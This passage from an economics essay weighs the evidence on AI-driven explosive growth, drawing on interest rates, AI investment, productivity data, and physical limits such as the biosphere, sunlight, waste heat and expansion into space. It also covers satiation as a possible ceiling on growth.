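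Low interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors do not confidently expect explosive growth soon, but poor evidence against a small probability of it. The lab describes current rates as elevated but not clearly outside their historical range. A rise of less than a percentage point could come from a small chance of explosive growth or from government borrowing.

Nordhaus instead expected real interest rates to fall to zero as growth accelerated. This is hard to reconcile with his own equations, in which an additional unit of capital eventually produces output proportional to A, which keeps rising. The reasoning of Chow and colleagues fits the model better.

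### What AI companies are spending

Businesses also reveal their expectations through what they build. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, start from the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. It rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, and is forecast to reach about $755 billion in 2026 and an estimated $1,090 billion in 2027. The 2026 figure equals 2.4 percent of American GDP, compared with about 1.5 percent at the peak of the telecommunications boom in the late 1990s, although some of the money is spent abroad.

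In Wachter and Wachter's model, a firm's best amount of capital is proportional to its productivity. If firms expand their capital this much and expect the last data centre to just cover its cost, they must believe that productivity in the AI sector has jumped by a factor of about 2.7. That jump alone would add about 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030. Wachter and Wachter then allow for further jumps of the same size, with a 50 percent chance each year for two years. The abstract gives a range of 5 to 58 extra points by 2030, while the introduction puts the most extreme scenario at about 40.

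Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* accepts the spending as a good measure of what AI firms believe, but notes that the growth figures also depend on assumptions about market power and the probability of booms. The belief is also concentrated. The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026) found that all the growth in capital and research spending by listed firms came from the largest companies that were positive about AI. These firms know more about AI than outsiders do, but they could still be wrong, as telecommunications firms were in the 1990s.

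In the study, the risk-free interest rate rises by only about half a point, while the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises by about 3 points. Uncertainty about the boom makes safe assets more valuable, which holds their yields down. In the one-in-ten example, the interest rate also rises by only 0.8 points, while expected growth over the decade rises by 1.4 points a year. The yield on safe government bonds, which the Stanford tracker follows, may therefore be one of the less sensitive indicators.

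In the model's mildest scenario, productivity in the AI sector jumps once and does not jump again before 2030, after which the chance of another jump is about 4 percent a year. The first jump is enough to justify the spending forecast for 2027. The investment surge is evidence that firms expect much higher AI productivity, but it doesn't show whether they expect productivity to keep rising or reach a ceiling.

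### Do the statistics lag behind AI?

The latest US productivity figures show no dramatic growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports that output per hour in American business outside farming rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that it grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in that quarter, but only 0.3 percent in manufacturing. The 2.1 and 3.6 percent figures together imply an annual rate of about 1.6 percent over the previous three quarters. On Roodman's fitted curve for world output, growth would by now be close to 9 percent.

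Economists interpret such numbers differently. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, estimated 2025 productivity growth at about 2.7 percent and saw the start of a "harvest phase" for AI. The economist Torsten Slok saw no sign of AI in the macroeconomic data. A few months later, the lab's tracker listed labour productivity growth as neutral.

A more basic objection is that these statistics would lag behind AI even if an explosion had begun. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, write that with a general-purpose technology, capabilities usually improve and costs fall first, then firms adopt it and invest, and only then does measured productivity rise. *The Productivity J-Curve* gives a reason the statistics also mislead during this process. Firms adopting a new technology spend heavily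 on things like retraining and reorganising, which the accounts mostly don't count as output, so measured productivity is too low at first and too high later, when that spending raises output.

In the second half of the productivity J-curve, as earlier intangible investments raise measured output, productivity growth could appear to accelerate and then slow. Someone watching only productivity might mistake the slowdown for a technological limit.

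One reply is that the lag differs between indicators. Interest rates and investment respond to expectations, so they should move before productivity does. Nordhaus notes that the shares of capital and information are calculated from money values, so errors in measuring prices and output hardly affect them. A second reply is that no plausible lag could hide growth of 20 or 30 percent a year for long. These replies work well against the claim that an economic explosion is already under way, but are much weaker against the claim that one will start soon, especially if it starts inside AI research, where Trammell and Korinek expect little warning in the usual indicators.

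### Why a negative result says little about a ceiling

All of these tests look for acceleration. If they find none, a low ceiling may be going to prevent any explosion, an explosion may be a long way off, or slow adoption may be holding one back. The table compares four economies. The first follows a hyperbola with φ = 1 and has no ceiling. The second has the same feedback with a logistic brake and a headroom of 10. The third has no ceiling but much weaker feedback (φ = 0.25). The fourth matches the first, except that new technology takes 15 years to reach the economy, and growth was a steady 2 percent beforehand.

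| Growth of technology per year | Now | In 10 years | In 20 years | In 40 years | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 10% | Singularity in year 50 |
| Headroom of 10 | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.6% | 4.2% | Growth peaks at 5%, then fades |
| Weak feedback | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.2% | 2.5% | Singularity in year 200 |
| Slow adoption | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.2% | 4.0% | Singularity in year 65 |

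After ten years, the four growth rates differ by at most half a percentage point, well within the normal variation of productivity statistics. After forty years, the economy with a low ceiling and the one with slow adoption still have almost identical growth rates, although growth in the first is about to peak and the second is 25 years from a singularity. Weak links, which delay an acceleration until machines can do nearly every task, would produce a path similar to that of slow adoption.

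A positive result would be more informative. If technology itself grew 20 percent a year on the hyperbola with a logistic brake, the headroom at the start must have been at least 40. But Nordhaus's threshold applies to output, which can grow that fast with much less headroom. In the AK economy of the earlier examples, where machines do all the work and A starts at 0.4, a headroom of about 3 is enough.

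### An explosion followed by a plateau

Nordhaus's model has no ceiling on A. He considered the objection that physical laws must impose one, and answered that the energy needed for a calculation had fallen about ten-trillionfold since the ENIAC computer of the 1940s. If a ceiling is added, the result depends on its height. In the 50-year example, growth never stops if A can rise more than about 140-fold, because machines can then replace themselves faster than they wear out. If A can rise 1,000-fold, output growth settles at 30 percent a year.

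With a headroom of 50, A reaches its ceiling in year 39. Output growth drops immediately from 13 percent to 7 percent, falls to 3.5 percent over the next twenty years, and eventually reaches zero. Capital's share keeps rising throughout, from 64 percent when A stops growing to 71 percent twenty years later and 81 percent in the end. A test based on a rising capital share would therefore stay positive long after the explosion had ended.

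The table shows how the main indicators would behave, with the capital-output ratio measured by what capital cost to build.

| Indicator | During the acceleration | Technology stuck, machines still multiplying | Technology and output both level off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total factor productivity growth | Rises | Drops to zero | Drops to zero |
| Output growth | Rises | Stays high | Fades to zero |
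| Real interest rate | Rises | Stays high | Falls |
| Capital's share of income | Rises | Close to 100% | Stays high |
| Capital-output ratio | Falls | Constant | Rises, then constant |
| Growth in energy use | Rises | Probably stays high | Fades |

Total factor productivity is the only indicator here that responds to a ceiling on technology whether or not output levels off. If its growth collapsed while output kept growing quickly, that would be good evidence that the number of machines was growing while technology stayed fixed. Such an economy would still meet the Stanford tracker's definition of a transformed economy, which requires only that capital accumulation can drive growth without labour.

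In the last column, the tracker would probably rate several of the shares strong and most of the growth rates neutral. Its present ratings are similar, with four of its six shares but only one of its five growth rates rated mild or strong. The similarity is a coincidence, because an economy on such a plateau would already have gone through a burst of very fast growth, and the American economy has not.

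Bond yields could in principle show a plateau in advance. Suppose investors were sure that consumption would rise fivefold over the next ten years and then stop growing. With the same ρ and θ as before, a ten-year bond would yield about 17 percent a year and a thirty-year bond about 6.4 percent, which implies a rate of only 1 percent for the last twenty years. If investors expected growth to continue at that pace, both bonds would yield 17 percent. The gap between the two yields would show when investors expected growth to end, but not whether they expected a limit on technology or some fixed factor to end it. The tracker follows only the ten-year rate, and at today's yields any signal would be very faint.

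## What physical limits say about the height of the ceiling

Neither ancient records nor current statistics can show how high a distant ceiling is, so several writers have tried to work out the limits from facts outside economics, such as the supply of sunlight, the number of atoms in the galaxy, or the speed at which forests and fisheries renew themselves. These calculations cap the supply of a fixed factor. A cap on output also requires an assumption about how much output each unit of the factor can yield, and most of the disagreement is about that assumption.

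### The biosphere as a fixed factor

The economist Partha Dasgupta (2024), in *Human Impact on the Biosphere*, writes humanity's yearly demand on nature as

Ny/α

Here N is population, y is income per person, and α is the efficiency with which the economy turns nature's goods and services into output. (It has no connection with the exponents and shares that α stood for earlier.) On the supply side is G, the rate at which the biosphere renews itself. Demand can exceed G for a time, just as a fleet can catch more fish than are born, but the stock then shrinks. Output can stay at a given level indefinitely only if

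Ny ≤ α·G

If α and G both have upper limits, so does sustainable output. This limits output without putting a ceiling on the technology level A.

The efficiency α combines output per unit taken from nature (α_X) with output per unit of waste that nature has to absorb (α_Z):

1/α = 1/α_X + 1/α_Z

This is the average-speed rule from the discussion of weak links. If the two efficiencies were equal today and extraction became perfectly efficient, α would only double. Improving one can also worsen the other. For example, solar panels cut carbon emissions but need metals, and mining metals often destroys forest.

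Dasgupta defends the limit on α by arguing that, just as no engine can turn all of its heat into work, no economy could process its waste so well that it made no further demands on nature. This is hard to dispute as a claim about materials, but α is measured in dollars per unit of nature's services, and the limit on engines does not cap what people will pay for the work an engine does. The chapter assumes that α has a maximum and gives no figure for it.

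Researchers at the Global Footprint Network estimate that demand on the biosphere was about equal to its regeneration around 1970 and 1.7 times its regeneration by 2019. *Population, Ecological Footprint and the Sustainable Development Goals* (Dasgupta, Dasgupta and Barrett, 2021) calculates how fast α would have to rise to close that gap by 2030. If output grew 3.4 percent a year and the biosphere shrank 1.2 percent a year, α would have to rise 10 percent a year, compared with about 3.5 percent between 1992 and 2014. Even if output stayed constant and damage to the biosphere almost stopped, α would have to rise 5.5 percent a year.

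They stress that these estimates are crude, especially α, which they infer from the other growth rates. In their numbers, α grew slightly faster than output, so demand on nature hardly changed, and the gap widened because the biosphere was shrinking. The gap is good evidence of overuse, but it doesn't show that efficiency is near its maximum. If G stayed at its present level, α would have to rise 1.7-fold to make today's output sustainable, and a tenfold rise would allow about 5.9 times today's output.

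Dasgupta (2024), in *How Many People Can Earth Support in Comfort?*, holds technology fixed and finds that Earth could sustain about 3.3 billion people at $20,000 a head, or 9 billion at about $11,840. To the objection that technology will improve, Dasgupta replies that as long as nature is free to use, inventors will keep economising on labour and machines rather than on nature. Governments could change that incentive by charging for nature's services. The Economist, in *How should economists think about biodiversity?*, accepted that a maximum sustainable GDP must exist but judged that it does not bind yet, partly because governments spend 5 to 7 percent of world GDP on subsidies that encourage waste.

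### Ideas that save resources

In *Growth embedded in a finite Earth*, Brock and Xepapadeas (2025) examine whether research could keep raising α fast enough for growth to continue. Their model includes "brown" research, which can lead to goods that use more of the biosphere, and "green" research, which can lead to goods that use less. They derive conditions under which growth is feasible with no net impact on the biosphere. In an earlier paper with the same main title, Brock and Xepapadeas (2024) concluded that research on saving emissions and natural inputs must expand rapidly. Since the richest tenth of people own about 76 percent of the world's wealth, they also called for a rapid fall in environmentally damaging consumption.

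A minimum condition follows directly from Dasgupta's inequality. Once demand equals regeneration,

growth of output ≤ growth of α + growth of G

G cannot grow forever on a finite planet, so in the long run α has to grow as fast as output. If ideas for saving resources get harder to find at the rate estimated for the American economy (β = 3, with λ = 1), research effort has to grow 6 percent a year to keep α growing 2 percent a year. If the best possible α is a hundred times today's, growth of 2 percent ends after about 230 years, however many researchers there are. Green research can postpone the limit for a long time, but can remove it only if α has no maximum.

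*The Entropy Law and the impossibility of perpetual economic growth* (2013) contains a stricter result, a "theorem of limited growth", under which the material scale of the economy can grow responsibly only after innovation has enlarged the effective stock of ecosystem services. A corollary is that all such growth is irresponsible while the threshold for even one ecosystem remains unknown. This depends on a very cautious definition of responsibility that rules out any risk of irreversible collapse. The corollary also concerns matter and energy, so it leaves open whether an economy of constant material scale could keep producing things of greater value.

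### Sunlight and waste heat

Energy is easier to measure than ecosystem services. The world uses about 19 terawatts (trillion watts). The Earth intercepts sunlight over a disc of its own width at 1,361 watts per square metre, a total of about 174,000 terawatts, or 9,000 times present use. The Sun as a whole emits 3.8 × 10^26 watts, about 2 × 10^13 times present use.

Erdil and Besiroglu start from 44,000 terawatts of sunlight and 40 terawatts of energy use, which leave room for only a thousandfold increase. Their sunlight figure is a quarter of the usual one, the result of multiplying the average over day and night by the area of the Earth's disc instead of its whole surface. Their figure for energy use is about double the usual one. Elsewhere in the same paper they put energy use at 0.01 percent of sunlight, which agrees with the ratio of 9,000 that the usual figures give. At 30 percent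 annual growth, the discrepancy moves the limit by only eight years.

If output per unit of energy stays constant, energy use grows as fast as output, and an economy growing at a rate g reaches M times its present energy use after

t = ln(M) / ln(1 + g)

Heat sets a further limit, which the physicist Tom Murphy has popularised. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. *Growth and inequalities in a physicist's view* (2020) describes this balance by treating the Earth as a "grey body", which radiates somewhat less than a perfect emitter would. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so if people add a fraction x to the 122,000 terawatts of sunlight that the Earth absorbs, its average surface temperature, now about 288 kelvin (15°C), becomes roughly

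T = 288 · (1 + x)^(1/4)

| Limit | Multiple of present energy use | Years at 2% growth | Years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat warms the surface by 1°C | 90 | 227 | 17 |
| Economy uses all the sunlight reaching Earth | 9,000 | 460 | 35 |
| Waste heat brings the surface to 100°C | 11,600 | 473 | 36 |
| Economy uses the Sun's entire output | 2 × 10^13 | 1,550 | 117 |

The heat limits apply to energy that would not otherwise have warmed the Earth, such as fusion or power beamed down from space. Solar panels on the ground add little heat because they mostly redirect sunlight that the ground would have absorbed. The formula also leaves out feedbacks such as extra water vapour, which would make the warming larger. An economy that had grown that much could presumably move its hottest industries off the planet, so heat limits activity on Earth more than the total size of the economy.

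At 2 percent growth all these dates are centuries away. At 30 percent, the first three fall within a working lifetime.

### Why space allows only cubic growth

Leaving the Earth raises the limit enormously but doesn't restore exponential growth. An expanding civilisation can't spread faster than light, so after t years it occupies at most a sphere with a radius of t light years. The volume of a sphere rises with the cube of its radius, and so do the energy and matter inside it if they are spread evenly. Resources therefore grow at a rate of about

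3/t

The volume of space reachable by expanding at the speed of light grows by less than 30 percent a year after about 11 years and by less than 2 percent a year after about 150. After a thousand years, the next doubling takes another 260 years.

Cubic growth is also a generous assumption, because the galaxy is a disc only about a thousand light years thick. An expansion would soon run out of stars above and below and continue sideways, where the volume grows with the square of the radius. The stars of the whole galaxy emit very roughly 10^24 times present energy use. An economy growing 30 percent a year would need all of that energy after about 210 years, when light leaving the Earth today would have crossed about one five-hundredth of the galaxy's width. The accelerating expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so the total resources within reach are finite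 as well.

In the fixed-factor models, Z could grow for a very long time, but more and more slowly. Lasting exponential growth in output would have to come from producing more from each unit of energy and matter.

### Ten thousand years of 2 percent growth

Robin Hanson and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, have both argued that even ordinary growth cannot last over the long run. Growth of 2 percent a year for 10,000 years, about as long as people have farmed, multiplies output by about 10^86. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so each atom would have to support a million economies the size of today's. The galaxy contains at most 10^70 atoms, so after about 8,100 years each of those would have to produce as much as today's entire world economy.

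The usual reply is that output is value, which can grow without using more matter. A better film takes no more energy to show than a bad one. The economist Sjak Smulders (1995) argues that physical flows have limits, notably because of the entropy law, but that economic value may still grow as knowledge replaces natural inputs. The twentieth century offers some support for this. According to Dasgupta, industrial output rose 40-fold while energy use rose 16-fold, so output per unit of energy rose 2.5-fold, or 0.9 percent a year. But that efficiency gain accounts for only about a quarter of the growth in industrial output, and the rest came with more energy.

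Dasgupta also objects to the idea of a "weightless" economy because small devices still consist of materials, and people who earn money from weightless products spend much of it on heavy ones. The world uses about 90 billion tonnes of raw materials a year, compared with an estimated sustainable rate of 50 billion, and the OECD's projection for 2060 implies about 180 billion. These objections are strong for the coming decades, but they don't show that value per tonne has a maximum.

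Murphy's argument goes further. It assumes that energy supply is fixed, output grows 2 percent a year, and energy, now perhaps 5 percent of income, keeps its present price. After a thousand years, output would be 400 million times larger, and one average person's annual income would buy all the world's energy. Nobody would sell an essential input on those terms, so its price would have to rise. The argument rules out growth with energy that stays cheap, but growth could continue with energy keeping its share of income, as long as other inputs could keep replacing it.

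Physics gives a deeper reason to expect a maximum. The Bekenstein bound, which Erdil and Besiroglu include in their list of fundamental limits, implies that a finite region containing finite energy has only a finite number of distinguishable states. If the value of what an economy produces depends only on how it arranges its matter and energy, one of these states must be the best, so in principle value per unit of resource cannot rise for ever. Measured growth might still continue, because statisticians calculate it by linking comparisons between neighbouring years. If tastes kept changing, such an index might go on rising with no lasting improvement in anything.

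The proof doesn't give a useful figure for the ceiling. The number of possible arrangements is vastly larger than 10^86, so the proof doesn't rule out a very high ceiling. But Akerlof's objection that most combinations are useless, like chicken ice cream, applies here too.

### When people have enough

Growth might also stop because people no longer want more. In *Comments from reviewer*, an anonymous reviewer of Davidson's report on explosive growth estimated when this might happen. The reviewer assumed that one person could consume at most $4 billion a year, roughly the increase in Bill Gates's fortune between 2017 and 2018. World output per head was about $23,000, so at 30 percent growth the average person would reach this limit in about 46 years, or about 56 years with a population of 100 billion. At 2 percent growth it would take 600 to 800 years.

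The increase in a billionaire's fortune is a poor measure of consumption, because billionaires spend only a small part of it. If the limit were $40 million a year, the average person would reach it in 28 years. The reviewer's economy would also reach the energy limit before satiation. Raising everyone to $4 billion a year multiplies output about 174,000-fold, which at constant output per unit of energy would take 19 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Satiation at that level would therefore require a large gain in energy efficiency, or industry in space.

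Davidson replied that better technology could raise consumption further without using more resources. The reviewer agreed that growth might continue for many reasons, but suggested that people with enough of everything might want more variety. Innovation and happiness could then keep rising while measured output per person did not.

In the formula behind the interest-rate calculations, θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If θ is 2, a tenfold rise in consumption gives people 90 percent of the benefit of infinite consumption, so they would have little reason to save or do research for the remaining tenth. If θ is 1 or less, the possible benefit from rising consumption has no limit.

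Under satiation, better technology would still be possible but nobody would look for it, so satiation is not a technological ceiling. Whether it happens also depends on whose wants count. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that AI systems might own property and buy things for themselves, and their demand need not stop where a person's does. Governments competing for military power might never have enough either.

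### Are the limits too far away to matter?

Erdil and Besiroglu consider it "very unlikely" that fundamental physical limits would block explosive growth this century, because those limits are so far away. They estimate that physical limits allow 10^40 computing operations a year on Earth, enough to run 10^17 virtual workers, about ten million times the present population. Even if each worker used as much energy as a person does now, there would be room for a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold expansion.

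They take ordinary shortages more seriously. Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, which leaves room for growth of nearly a hundredfold. They calculate that this would permit explosive growth even with no gains in efficiency, if full automation took 20 years or less. They also make a rough statistical estimate of the chance of a new bottleneck. Growth has sped up about thirtyfold since the beginning of farming, and one new bottleneck, slow population growth, appeared along the way. A standard rule for rare events then gives a probability of about 40 percent that another will appear before growth speeds up tenfold. They think the true figure is much lower, because labour and capital together seem to have nearly constant returns, and a single past bottleneck is in any case very little evidence for a probability.

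Their answer is persuasive for the question they ask. Their definition of explosive growth requires only one year in which output exceeds its previous peak by 30 percent. A limit of a hundred times present output can't prevent such a year, but it would end growth at that pace within 18 years. Their argument is therefore much stronger on whether explosive growth can start than on how far it can go.

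The comparison with sunlight also treats all unused energy as available. By Dasgupta's account, people already appropriate 20 to 40 percent of what plants on land produce from sunlight. On that measure, use could grow only 2.5 to 5 times, compared with 9,000 times in the energy calculation. Plants store only a small fraction of the energy that falls on them, while solar panels convert about a fifth, so an economy that needs electricity has far more room to grow than one that needs crops and forests.

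The dispute therefore depends on whether machines can replace what the biosphere does. Dasgupta thinks they mostly cannot. Pollination, clean water, fertile soil and a stable climate complement one another, so running down any one of them eventually damages the rest. In task-based terms, they are weak links, and more computing would not make up for losing them. Erdil and Besiroglu look instead at inputs such as energy, land and machines, which an economy can expand or use more intensively. If AI can make food without farmland and clean water without wetlands, the room for growth that Erdil and Besiroglu describe is the relevant one, but machines would then have to do work that ecosystems now do for free.

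### How far apart the estimates are

Estimates of maximum output, as a multiple of present output, start below 1 because present output already exceeds what the biosphere can sustain at present efficiency. Limits on plant growth suggest a multiple of 2.5 to 5, limits on land a little under 100, sunlight 9,000, and the Sun's whole output 2 × 10^13. All these estimates hold efficiency constant. The table shows how many years of 30 percent growth each energy limit would allow if output per unit of energy could also rise.

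| Energy limit | Efficiency constant | Tenfold gain | Thousandfold gain | Millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1°C of waste heat | 17 | 26 | 43 | 70 |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 35 | 43 | 61 | 87 |
| The Sun's entire output | 117 | 126 | 143 | 169 |

The range is again much narrower in years than in output. A millionfold gain in efficiency adds only 53 years, and all twelve cases end within two centuries. At 2 percent growth, the same cases take between 227 and more than 2,200 years.

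Two assumptions produce most of the spread in estimates of the ceiling. The first is whether the economy depends on the Earth's ecosystems, on the sunlight that reaches the planet, or on the Sun and other stars. Physicists know the size of each resource quite well; the Sun, for example, emits 3.8 × 10^26 watts. The second assumption is output per unit of resource. Carnot's theorem and similar results apply to single processes, not to the economy as a whole, and nobody knows how many dollars' worth of output a watt could produce with the best possible technology. That figure depends on what people would want as much as on what they could build.
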